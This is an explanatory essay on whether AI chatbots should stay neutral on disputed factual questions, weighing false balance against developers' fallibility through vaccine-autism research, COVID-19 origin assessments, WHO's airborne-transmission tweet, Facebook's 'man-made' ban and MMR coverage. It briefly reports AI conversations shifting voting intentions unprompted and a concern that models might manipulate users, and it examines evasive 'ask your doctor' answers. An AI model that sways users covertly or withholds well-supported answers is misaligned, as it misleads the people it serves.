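# The objection that neutral AI answers entrench error through false balance

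## Neutral answers, verdicts and false balance

Developers of AI chatbots have to decide how their systems should answer when the public disagrees about a matter of fact. Some people argue that the systems should stay neutral, because developers make mistakes and a product that very many people consult should not take sides where its makers may be wrong. Critics object that neutrality can also entrench mistakes. When the evidence strongly favours one position, an answer that presents two positions as equals misleads readers and gives those who already hold the mistaken view no reason to drop it. Critics of journalism call this fault false balance and have long complained of it in newspapers.

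How much harm neutrality does depends on the evidence behind the question. Whether childhood vaccines cause autism and how COVID-19 began are both disputed factual questions, meaning that each has a true answer that evidence bears on, and many people disagree about it. But the evidence strongly favours the view that vaccines do not cause autism, while official assessments of how COVID-19 began are divided.

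### Four answers to the vaccine question

The suspicion that vaccines cause autism spread after a 1998 paper, since retracted, on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Researchers have since looked for a link in very large groups of children. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen, Frisch and colleagues, 2019) followed about 657,000 Danish children and found autism no more common among those who had the MMR vaccine than among those who had not. Fewer studies cover some of the other infant vaccines. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used that gap to justify withdrawing its plain statement that vaccines do not cause autism, but the new wording did not alter the studies' results.

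An AI system could give a balanced answer:

> People disagree about whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Health authorities see no link. Many parents, and some doctors, believe there is one and want more research.

Every sentence in the neutral answer is true, but a reader learns only who believes what, not which belief the studies support. The reader will naturally infer that the evidence is about evenly balanced.

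It could withhold a conclusion:

> This is a sensitive subject on which people hold strong views, so it would be better to discuss it with your doctor.

A reader learns nothing about vaccines from this answer, and may guess either that nobody knows or that somebody would rather not say. Both answers are neutral because neither contains a verdict, meaning a judgment that one position is right or better supported.

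A flat verdict is one given as certain, with no stated degree of confidence:

> No. Vaccines do not cause autism.

Now the reader has the right answer, but no means of telling it from a wrong one delivered in the same tone.

The last option is longer:

> Vaccines almost certainly do not cause autism. Confidence is about 99% for the MMR vaccine. A study of about 657,000 Danish children found no more autism among those given the vaccine. Confidence is somewhat lower for some other infant vaccines because fewer studies cover them. This answer should change if several large studies by separate teams found more autism in vaccinated children, after allowing for family history.

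From this answer, a reader learns which way the evidence points, how strongly, why, and what would change the verdict. But the wording alone does not make the verdict calibrated or revisable. It is calibrated only if the 99% (an illustrative figure) matches how often such verdicts prove true, and revisable only if the developer changes the answer should the contrary studies appear.

Of the four, only the balanced answer is false balance in the strict sense, because it presents positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The withheld conclusion leaves out the same information but makes no comparison. Adding one sentence would do much to correct the balanced answer, for instance "Large studies in several countries have looked for a link and have not found one." This is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers how much evidence or expert opinion supports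 each position. How far such statements correct a reader's impression has to be tested by experiment.

### Why COVID-19's origin is different

For the origin of COVID-19, a neutral answer comes much closer to the state of the evidence. In the World Health Organization's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a group of outside scientific advisers judged that the available scientific data best support spillover from animals. They could not rule out a laboratory accident or properly assess that possibility, because China had not supplied the staff health records and biosafety documents they had asked for. They called the question of origin inconclusive until more data arrive. Of the group's 27 original members, three asked for their names to be left off the report and a fourth resigned. The other 23 later restated the finding in Nature's *COVID's origins*.

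US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The latest known count comes from a January 2025 memo of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments. As described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the Council favoured a natural one. The CIA had only just taken its position, with low confidence and without new intelligence, according to HealthDay's *CIA now backs lab leak theory for COVID-19 but confidence remains low* (2025), and it still considered both origins plausible. Free Malaysia Today's *German spy agency concludes Covid virus likely leaked from lab* (2025) relays two German newspapers' account of a 2020 assessment by Germany's foreign intelligence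 service, which put the likelihood of an accidental release at 80% to 90%.

| Body | Position | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's advisory group (June 2025) | Animal origin best supported; laboratory accident not excluded | No figure; "inconclusive" |
| CIA (January 2025) | Laboratory origin more likely | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory origin more likely | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | Laboratory origin more likely | Low |
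| Four other US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural origin more likely | Low in 2021; later levels not fully public |
| German foreign intelligence (2020) | Accidental laboratory release | 80–90% likely |
| Chinese government (April 2025) | Arrival on frozen goods from abroad | None given |

The entries in the last column do not all measure the same thing. In US intelligence, "low confidence" describes the scope and quality of the information behind a judgement, not the probability that it is right, so the CIA's statement does not show whether the agency thinks a laboratory origin is slightly or much more likely. The German figure is a probability, but the evidence behind it remains largely secret.

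Later releases have not settled how COVID-19 originated. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, published nearly 400 pages of records under a headline blaming US-funded research in Wuhan. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* describes one of the records, a May 2020 assessment in which analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave equal weight to three scenarios: natural emergence, a natural virus escaping from a laboratory, and a modified virus escaping from one. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, found no intelligence assessment in the documents that supported the headline. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports that in late November a retired CIA officer was still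 contesting the government's reasons for withholding further records.

So an AI system gives its reader a fair picture if it sets out both main hypotheses and reports that official bodies disagree, mostly with low confidence. A flat verdict for either hypothesis would be misleading. A system that copied the CIA's position would have switched from no verdict to a laboratory origin in January 2025 without any new intelligence to justify the change.

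Even on an open question such as the origin of Covid-19, an answer can create false balance by including explanations with too little support. WHO's advisers found no new evidence for the frozen-goods hypothesis and no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation over natural evolution. The US agencies disagree about the virus's origin but agree that nobody developed it as a biological weapon. An answer that listed frozen food, a weapon and an infected animal as three live possibilities would therefore be falsely balanced.

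### Fallibility, calibration and entrenchment

Calling a developer fallible means that some of its verdicts may be wrong even when it has taken care, and that it cannot reliably tell which. Everyone is fallible in this sense about nearly everything. Being fallible doesn't determine how often the developer is wrong, and a developer may well be wrong far more often about the origin of a virus than about whether vaccines cause autism.

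Calibration deals with that rate. A system is calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*, a share *p* of the verdicts it states at that level are true:

P(verdict is true | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

If a system is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should turn out right. Checking this requires many verdicts whose truth has since become known. Calibration alone is not enough. On a set of yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes, a system that replied "50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A useful system also moves its confidence away from 50% wherever the evidence allows.

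Entrenchment is the persistence of a mistaken belief because something slows or blocks its correction. This happens when better evidence exists but doesn't reach people or doesn't persuade them. A belief that is wrong for a week, until better evidence comes in, is just an error. A confident wrong verdict repeated everywhere could entrench an error, and so could a neutral answer that leaves out the decisive evidence.

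### False balance in the newspapers

The complaint about false balance gets much of its credibility from a count of newspaper articles. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading US newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, *Los Angeles Times*, *Washington Post* and *New York Times*) for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543, excluding opinion pieces and letters, and took about every sixth one for a sample of 636. They sorted the articles that dealt with the causes of warming into four groups: articles that presented only the case for a human contribution, gave both sides but stressed the human contribution, gave a balanced account, or gave both sides but stressed doubt. In a trial run, the two coders agreed 93% of the time.

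Of the 340 articles on causes, 52.65% were balanced, giving roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained it. Another 35.29% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which the researchers thought closest to the science. The rest either stressed doubt (6.18%) or gave only the human explanation (5.88%).

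In 1988 and 1989, most coverage stressed the human contribution to global warming. Balanced coverage dominated from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this to a professional norm rather than to partisan reporters. They cite earlier research by Dunwoody and Peters, who called balance a "surrogate for validity checks". A reporter without the time or training to judge a scientific claim quotes both sides instead. People now defend neutral AI with similar reasoning.

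One weakness of the study is that it measures fifteen years of coverage against a broadly constant consensus. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body whose reports served as the benchmark, grew more confident over the period and did not report a "discernible" human effect until the mid-1990s. Some balanced articles from 1991 probably reflected the science of their day more fairly than the same articles would have in 2002. The study also counted articles and did not test what readers came to believe.

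Television followed the same norm, and about 70% of US news segments on the causes of climate change from 1995 to 2004 were balanced. Then the practice declined. Maxwell Boykoff's follow-up, *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007), found that US newspaper coverage no longer diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2005 and 2006. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers across five countries. About 90% represented the human contribution accurately, though several conservative papers did noticeably worse.

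### Questions of value

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded how newspapers covered action on climate change. They found that 78.20% of articles balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones, and they counted this as bias too. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), an Inkstain blog post, granted that the study had found a real false-balance problem in reporting on the science, but objected that it conflated scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done.

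The objection is a good one. Whether humans are warming the planet is a factual question. How much people should give up now to limit future warming depends partly on facts and partly on what they care about. Evidence can't settle the second part, so an answer that sets out several positions on the question doesn't misreport the evidence. The same distinction applies to vaccines. Whether they cause autism is a factual question, but whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children also involves liberty and the protection of others. A balanced answer about school rules can still create false balance if it presents the autism claim as a plausible reason for one side.

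For contested values, neutrality can have a fairly exact meaning. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that as many people as possible on each side, and an equal share on every side, should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective. The test measures approval, so it has no built-in check on evidence. Applied mechanically to vaccines and autism, it could penalise a plain statement of what the studies found if believers in the link thought it unfair. Stray wants AI systems to be able to change people's minds, and argues that better facts and arguments should persuade.

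### The fallibility argument and the objection

A fallibility argument moves from "the developer may be wrong" to a rule about what its AI should say. The version that supports neutrality goes like this:

1. A developer may be wrong about a disputed factual question and cannot reliably tell which of its verdicts are the wrong ones.
2. Its AI gives much the same answer to very many people, so a wrong verdict produces correlated error: the same mistake reaches all of them at once because they share one source.
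3. The AI should therefore give neutral answers to disputed factual questions.

The objection accepts that developers are fallible and disputes the conclusion:

1. Treating a question as open is also a judgement by the developer, which may also be wrong and which reaches just as many people.
2. When the evidence strongly favours one position, a neutral answer withholds the very information that could correct those who hold the other, and so can entrench their mistake.
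3. Fallibility alone therefore gives no reason to prefer neutral answers to verdicts; that choice depends on how likely each kind of mistake is, how much harm it does and how easily people can correct it.

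## The case for neutrality from developers' errors

Stated in full, the fallibility argument for neutral AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some beliefs that experts now treat as settled are false.
2. A developer cannot tell from the inside which ones.
3. A single AI system delivers its verdict to a vast public at once.
4. People who might have noticed the mistake defer to the system instead.
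5. So the system should not give verdicts on disputed factual questions.

Doctors and encyclopaedia editors also make mistakes they can't see, and nobody concludes that doctors should stop diagnosing. The argument relies on its claims about reach and deference to explain why an AI is different. A doctor who misunderstands a disease misleads hundreds of patients, and a colleague may disagree. An AI with the same misunderstanding would pass it to everyone who asked, possibly including the colleague who might otherwise have disagreed.

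*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives a reason to expect users to defer to AI. They can't follow how an AI reaches its answers but see it outperform people in many fields, so they may come to think it infallible. A human expert's mistakes are easier to detect because other people can partly reconstruct the reasoning. The paper describes a doctor who stops thinking a case through and adopts the AI's verdict. This account of how deference could develop is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often users defer.

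Two episodes from the COVID-19 pandemic test the premises. In both, an organisation with enormous reach took a firm position on a factual question and later abandoned it, though neither episode involved a chatbot.

### COVID-19 "is NOT airborne"

On 28 March 2020 WHO tweeted: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." In an attached card, it said the virus travels mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and advised people to stay a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands.

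The tweet was categorical, but WHO's technical staff were writing more cautiously that same week. WHO's scientific brief *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) described droplets and contact as the primary routes "according to current evidence". WHO also accepted that airborne spread might be possible during hospital procedures such as intubation, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. WHO seems to have worded the tweet so firmly for a practical reason. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, officials in newly affected countries were inspecting outbreaks in scarce hazmat suits, and WHO wanted to discourage what looked like excessive caution.

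Specialists objected at once. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission* (Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, 2023) is an account from the objectors' side. Lidia Morawska, an air-quality researcher, drafted a petition on 29 March and sent it to WHO on 1 April, backed by a group of 36 experts. WHO replied on 16 April that airborne spread was mainly limited to certain medical procedures. Two journals rejected a longer version of the petition before a third published it on 6 July as an open letter. The next day WHO acknowledged "evidence emerging" of airborne spread. It revised its brief on 9 July but still wrote with much more certainty about droplets than about aerosols, the fine particles that float in air.

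The public advice took longer to change fully. Almost 21 months after the tweet, WHO's question-and-answer page *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, dated 23 December 2021, stated that people can inhale the virus at close range and that aerosols can stay suspended in badly ventilated rooms. WHO's outgoing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, later conceded that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier "based on the available evidence", as quoted in The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made*.

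### How the premises fare against the airborne case

The belief behind the tweet was settled but wrong. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez et al., 2022) traces it to Charles Chapin, who argued around 1910 that respiratory infections spread mainly by touch or short-range spray. For about seven decades, the medical establishment resisted the idea that measles and chickenpox were airborne.

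One of their examples shows why such a mistake is hard to notice for the people making it. Military researchers reduced crowding in barracks and found that disease fell. They took this as proof of droplet spread, reasoning that distance shouldn't matter if the germs were airborne. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person exhaling them, so airborne spread would produce the same result. The researchers had run a test, but their existing belief determined how they interpreted it. A developer that checked its AI's verdicts against the expert literature of the time would have found support for the same mistake.

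Some people could see the mistake, though. According to *How Covid-19 spreads* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Tomlinson, 2022), WHO's expert group on infection control initially included no aerosol scientists, whereas in Japan such scientists were already advising the government. WHO could have discovered within days that well-qualified people disagreed. So the second premise holds for an institution that consults only its usual advisers, but is weaker for one that looks for dissent.

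WHO's verdict reached a very large audience. The British government gave the same message, and Facebook directed users to WHO's advice. By mid-April 2020 Facebook had directed over 2 billion people to material from WHO and other health authorities, and over 350 million had clicked through, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), by Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity. Correlated error would arise among AI systems in the same way, because different developers would probably have consulted the same authority and repeated the same mistake.

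Deference worked less simply than the fourth premise suggests. The specialists best placed to notice the mistake did notice it and said so, but others deferred, which delayed the correction. A journal reviewer who turned down the open letter in June 2020 argued that cases were falling with only the limited measures WHO advised, which gave "reasonable assurance" that the virus spread mainly by contact and perhaps by large droplets.

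Much of this history comes from people who took part in the dispute. Morawska led the petition, and Jimenez is one of her co-authors. But an independent body, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, has since reached a similar judgement about British guidance. Its 2026 *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* found that the initial guidance on infection control was flawed because it did not properly consider airborne spread.

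### What a neutral AI would have told people in March 2020

A balanced answer might have run:

> The WHO says the virus spreads through droplets and is not airborne. Some researchers think it may also spread through the air, and a laboratory study this month found that plausible.

The study existed at the time, and the Washington Examiner's *World Health Organization insists coronavirus not an airborne disease* contrasted its finding with WHO's tweet. An answer that presented both would have given readers a reason to open a window or avoid a crowded room, so it would probably have done more good than repeating the tweet. It might also have led some readers to buy the respirators that hospitals needed. An answer that withheld a conclusion, such as "scientists are still studying this, so please follow official advice", would have sent people back to WHO.

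But a rule of neutrality probably would not have produced the balanced answer in time. The rule covers questions on which many members of the public disagree, and in late March the argument was mostly among specialists. Morawska's group had even agreed to stay away from the media. An AI that was neutral only on publicly disputed questions might well have repeated WHO's verdict until July 2020, when the open letter made news around the world. By the end of 2021 the evidence for airborne spread was strong, and an AI that gave a balanced answer would have withheld the correct verdict.

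Japan's government worded its advice better. On 9 March 2020 the prime minister's office asked people to avoid places that combined poor ventilation, crowding and close conversation, while saying there was not yet enough evidence of how much this would help. Greenhalgh and colleagues contrast this with English advice from the same month, which dealt with handwashing, disinfecting surfaces and avoiding close contact with people who had symptoms, and implied much more certainty. The Japanese office was open about its uncertainty but not neutral, since it told people where infections were happening and what to do. Morawska and colleagues accept that there is no reliable counterfactual, so nobody can say how many infections similar advice would have prevented elsewhere.

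### Facebook's ban on "man-made"

On 8 February 2021 Facebook announced that it would remove posts claiming that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It had consulted WHO and other health organisations and described the claim as debunked. Pages, groups and accounts that kept sharing such claims also risked removal. On 26 May the company lifted the ban "in light of ongoing investigations". Fortune (2021) reported the reversal as President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin.

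Facebook had stopped ruling the claim out, but it had not found that the claim was true. The Lawrence Livermore analysts had not ruled it out in May 2020, but their assessment was secret at the time. A developer may likewise lack evidence that would change its verdict.

The February announcement also listed the claim that vaccines cause autism. Facebook called both this claim and the claim of a laboratory origin debunked, then reversed itself on the second. Large studies had tested the vaccine claim, but no comparable body of evidence excluded a laboratory origin. Anyone who had asked what evidence refuted each claim would have seen this difference, although the reversal appears to strongly support the second premise because Facebook evidently couldn't tell its sound verdict from its unsound one. A developer can't identify all its errors in advance, but it can often see that one verdict rests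 on far less evidence than another.

Facebook deleted users' posts, which went much further than giving a verdict. A fact-checker's "false" label, which Facebook already used on other posts, leaves the claim where people can read it and argue back. Removal takes away some of what people would need to discover that the judgment was wrong. An AI that wrongly told users the virus was natural would leave its critics free to publish. The Facebook case is therefore stronger evidence against suppressing claims than against giving verdicts. It would apply more directly to an AI that refused to explain the laboratory hypothesis or to help someone investigate it.

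Political pressure may also lead a company into error. *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) quotes a 2024 letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote that senior officials had pressed the company for months in 2021 to censor certain COVID-19 content. He called the pressure wrong but accepted that removal was the company's own decision. The quoted passage does not connect the pressure specifically to the ban on "man-made" claims.

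In March 2021 a neutral AI could have told users that nobody had established where the COVID-19 virus came from, and that a natural spillover and a laboratory accident were both possible. That would have been more accurate than calling the laboratory theory "debunked", and it would have helped anyone who asked, though it could not have restored the deleted posts.

### Three grounds for neutrality

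Defenders of neutrality often fail to distinguish three reasons for it. One is to avoid error, since an AI that gives no verdict cannot give a wrong one. In March 2020, such an AI would not have endorsed the claim in WHO's tweet.

Another reason for neutrality is to protect independent inquiry, a concern that goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. Even a correct verdict can do harm, because people who get used to being given the answer may stop looking for themselves, and the next mistake will then last longer. WHO corrected its position because specialists had spent years studying airborne infection while most of the medical establishment thought it unimportant. If students and journal editors had all taken an AI's word that the subject was closed, there might have been fewer such specialists to object.

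Both of these reasons assume that developers can be wrong. A developer that was never wrong would have no errors to avoid, and outsiders would have far less need to check its answers.

The remaining reason is trust: people on every side of a dispute should be able to use the same system without feeling that it belongs to their opponents. This reason doesn't depend on the developer making mistakes, since a developer that was right about everything could still lose the trust of half the public by stating its views. Trust also doesn't protect against error, as WHO's mistake spread as far as it did because governments and companies trusted WHO.

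Developers have less reason to worry about error as the evidence grows, so that worry doesn't justify staying neutral on whether vaccines cause autism. A developer that cares mainly about trust might still stay neutral, if saying plainly that they don't would drive away people who believe they do.

### What defenders of neutral AI argue

Recent defenders of neutrality argue mostly from trust and the danger of unwanted influence. Stray, who proposed an approval test for neutrality in 2025, expects AI to become the main way people learn about politics. He cites an experiment in which conversations with several AI models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, though nobody had told the models to persuade. He doubts that anyone could decide which side an AI should favour on every issue and in every election. He therefore proposes equal approval as "an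 essential democratic default" for use "in the absence of more specific knowledge", a qualification that is about as close as he comes to the argument from developers' fallibility.

In a much larger study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) say the purpose of neutrality is to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides. They would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several rival sources, each trusted by its own camp. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 from people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 from those on the liberal side. One-sided answers scored only slightly higher, about 0.75, from people who agreed with them, and below 0.5 from people who didn't.

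But the researchers deliberately chose questions of value and left disputes over facts to future work. They asked about carbon taxes, for example, rather than whether the climate is changing. Their ratings also measure approval, not whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. And Stray and colleagues want a number of widely used models to be neutral, not every AI.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for how its models behave, is mainly concerned with the company's power over values. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". On matters of fact, OpenAI makes truthfulness and objectivity the default, as "anchors for trust and predictability". It also wants its rules to be revisable, which implies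 that they may be wrong. None of this justifies withholding a well-supported factual verdict.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, describes its goal as a system that is both "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral", according to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026). These aims can conflict whenever one political camp is wrong about a fact. The paper's own concern is that a model that isn't neutral may work against its users, for instance by manipulating them, and that AI persuaders are cheaper than human canvassers and never tire. This comes closer to protecting independent inquiry than to avoiding error.

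The reasons these defenders give for neutrality apply best to questions of value, and none of the defenders relies mainly on the chance that a developer has its facts wrong. Anyone who wants to extend neutrality to questions about vaccines or viruses because developers can be wrong needs the fuller argument, including its last step.

### From "some verdicts will be wrong" to "give none"

If all four premises are true, some of an AI's verdicts will be wrong, those verdicts will reach a great many people, and the mistakes will be slow to come to light. To conclude that the AI should give no verdicts, a defender must also claim that wrong verdicts do more harm than correct ones do good. Applied to Facebook's list, a rule against verdicts would have prevented the company's mistake about the virus's origin, but it would also have denied users a correct answer about vaccines and autism.

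A defender could reply that the developer can't tell its good verdicts from its bad ones, so it has to give all of them or none. But the two cases suggest that partial sorting is possible. Facebook could have compared the evidence behind the claims on its list, and WHO had a more cautious text available when it posted the tweet. Sorting has limits, since even that text was wrong about how the virus mainly spread. Whether partial sorting is good enough depends on how often AI verdicts are wrong and how much more damage a mistake does when millions of people share it.

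The UK Covid-19 Inquiry drew a narrower lesson from the mistake about airborne transmission. It recommended that future guidance treat all plausible routes of transmission as possible "until sufficient evidence proves otherwise". Under that rule, a question stays open only until the evidence is sufficient. A rule that ties neutrality to public disagreement can keep the question open long after that, because people can go on disagreeing.

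## The objection that neutral answers preserve mistakes

Critics can point to five ways neutral answers help preserve a mistaken belief. Each works independently, so rewording an answer to avoid one may not prevent the others.

### Equal treatment implies equal evidence

In his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how speakers convey things they never state. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to help, so they expect her to believe what she says, keep to the point and give as much information as the conversation needs. If her words seem to fall short, they look for a reason. In one of Grice's examples, a professor writes a reference for a former student who is applying for a philosophy job, and says only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because otherwise the professor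 would have praised his work.

Suppose someone asks an AI whether maternity wards are busier during a full moon, and it replies that many midwives think so and statisticians disagree.

1. The reader assumes that the answer includes whatever would help most in settling the question.
2. If nearly all the evidence were on one side, that would be the most helpful thing to mention.
3. The answer doesn't mention it.
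4. So the reader concludes that neither side has much the better of the argument.

Grice noted that speakers can cancel an implication by adding to what they said. Stating how strongly the evidence supports each view would cancel the implication that the views have similar support. Grice's theory predicts that readers of a balanced report will otherwise infer this, but only experiments on such reports can measure how many do.

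### A withheld conclusion leaves an existing error alone

A man who believes that antibiotics cure colds asks an AI whether to take some left over from last winter. The AI replies that people have different views about antibiotics and that he should ask a pharmacist. He would have dropped his mistaken belief only if he had come across a reason to, and the answer contained none, so he may well take the tablets. Someone who already knew that antibiotics don't work on colds loses nothing by the same answer, so the harm falls on the people who are wrong.

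The man may also infer from the lack of a verdict that nobody knows whether antibiotics cure colds. Grice described a similar inference, in which someone asks where a friend lives, hears "somewhere in the South of France", and gathers that the speaker doesn't know the town. A developer could prevent the man's inference by having the AI admit that it never gives verdicts on medicines, but his original mistake would remain.

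### Neutrality rewards whoever manufactures a dispute

Suppose evidence mounts that an industrial solvent damages the kidneys. The manufacturer can buy advertisements and hire a few willing scientists until a sizeable part of the public is unsure, even though nobody has produced evidence that the solvent is safe. An AI that turns neutral whenever the public is divided will then stop telling people that the solvent is dangerous. Its neutrality makes the dispute look more real, which keeps people unsure and the AI neutral.

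Cigarette companies did something very similar to journalists. Researchers published the first solid evidence of smoking's harms in 1950, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, and the industry began trying to discredit it almost immediately. In 1969, staff at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, proposed adding defensive text about smoking and health to its advertisements. "Doubt is our product," they wrote. They reasoned that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a way of "establishing a controversy". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* names Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, as the probable author. The company produced such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

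The tobacco industry could also create doubt without lying. In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". According to the historian Robert Proctor in Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers*, executives said that they needed more evidence and that people should consider both sides.

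*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, argues that journalists' own standards made them vulnerable to manipulation. According to Farnam Street's account of the book, the tobacco industry persuaded the mass media that responsible journalists had to present both sides, then supplied editors with material for its own side. Even the celebrated broadcaster Edward R. Murrow gave the industry equal time, according to the book's FAQ.

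The tobacco industry also lobbied politicians and funded research, so nobody can say how much of the delay in accepting the evidence came from balanced journalism. But tobacco companies had to persuade editors to give them balanced coverage, and a developer whose AI stays neutral whenever the public disagrees gives it to the next such industry by policy. Researchers have since studied the same weakness in simulated networks of scientists, propagandists and journalists.

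### An unstated conclusion is hard to correct

If an AI states that vitamin C prevents colds, a doctor can check that claim against the clinical trials, publish the discrepancy and ask the developer to fix it. If the AI states that some people find vitamin C helpful and others don't, the doctor has no false claim to report. The system may still overrate the vitamin, and this mistake may affect which studies it mentions and in what order.

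WHO's tweet that COVID-19 was not airborne was wrong, but it gave aerosol scientists a definite claim to refute. Panzer's strategy gave the tobacco industry's critics much less to refute, because it avoided denying the charge.

People can check neutral answers, and critics go too far if they claim otherwise. Boykoff and Boykoff, for example, checked hundreds of balanced newspaper articles. But showing that a balanced article's omissions mislead people takes longer than showing that a sentence is false.

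### Calling a question open is also a judgment

No developer would have its AI stay neutral on whether the Earth is flat, although some people believe that it is. A developer with a neutrality rule must therefore decide which questions the rule covers. It may mistakenly treat an open question as settled, which gives readers an unwarranted verdict, or a settled question as open, which gives them false balance. The developer is still making a judgment, but at an earlier step, where readers are less likely to notice it.

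*A dangerous balancing act* (Grimes, 2019) reports that in 2011 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, criticised the broadcaster's coverage of climate change for "undue attention to marginal opinion" and blamed this on applying the impartiality guidelines too rigidly.

To avoid judging the evidence, a developer could count how many people hold each view, but it would still have to decide whom to count and how much disagreement makes a question open. By this method, the safety of the MMR vaccine would have counted as an open question in a 2002 survey of the British public, but might not have in most other countries that used the vaccine.

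### MMR in Britain after 1998

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 co-authors published a paper in the Lancet about 12 children with an unusual bowel syndrome. They suggested a link between the measles virus and autism or bowel disease. At a press conference, Wakefield went further and proposed replacing MMR with three single vaccines given a year apart. Lewis and Speers note in *Misleading media reporting?* (2003) that none of the co-authors endorsed this proposal and no country using MMR recommended it.

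MMR vaccination fell for six years. The figures up to 2003 come from a written answer in Hansard, the record of the UK parliament. The government's *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013) gives the low point and the recovery.

| Year ending in March | English children with MMR by age two | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 91.9% | Highest rate before the scare |
| 1998 | 90.8% | Lancet paper |
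| 1999 | 88.3% | |
| 2001 | 87.4% | Heavy news coverage in October 2000 and March 2001 |
| 2002 | 84.1% | Coverage peaks in February 2002 |
| 2003 | 81.8% | |
| 2004 | 79.9% | Ten co-authors retract in 2004 |
| 2013 | 92.3% | Measles outbreak around Swansea |

In some parts of the UK the rate went as low as 58%, according to *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*.

The story was at its biggest in early 2002, after the BBC's *Panorama* programme took up Wakefield's case and measles broke out in a London suburb. Lewis and Speers, of Cardiff University, examined 561 press, television and radio reports from late January to mid-September. Of these, 69% mentioned the possible link with autism, while only 37% mentioned the evidence that MMR was safe. Reporters often put both sides in a single sentence, saying that ministers insisted the vaccine was safe but some doctors linked it to autism.

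The Cardiff team also surveyed about 1,000 adults in April 2002 and another 1,000 in October. Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers report in *The media and public understanding of the MMR controversy* that the share who thought there was equal evidence on both sides rose from 39% in April to 53% in October. The share who thought most research supported Wakefield fell from 25% to 20%. In October only 23% knew that the weight of evidence was against a link.

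The correction took much longer than the scare. In 2004 ten of Wakefield's co-authors retracted, but he refused to join them. The Lancet withdrew the paper in 2010. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that he had carefully selected the children and that lawyers for parents suing vaccine makers had paid for some of his research. He lost his licence to practise. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* describes the study as fraudulent and its data as fabricated.

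By then many children who had missed vaccination were still unvaccinated as teenagers. *Confirmed cases of measles, mumps and rubella in England and Wales* lists 56 measles cases for 1998 and 2,030 for 2012. An outbreak centred on Swansea began in November 2012 and led to 447 confirmed cases in Mid and West Wales, 64 hospital admissions and one death. Public Health Wales' *Measles surveillance and epidemiology* attributes the outbreak to the area's low past vaccination rates.

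### How much of this did balance cause?

The Cardiff researchers blame balanced coverage for the widespread belief that the science was evenly split. They are probably right, since it is hard to see where else so many people would have got that idea. Tammy Boyce, who wrote a book on the episode, similarly argued that an objective account "would not have been balanced, because, in reality, the evidence was not balanced" (quoted in spiked's *Anti-MMR mania*, 2008).

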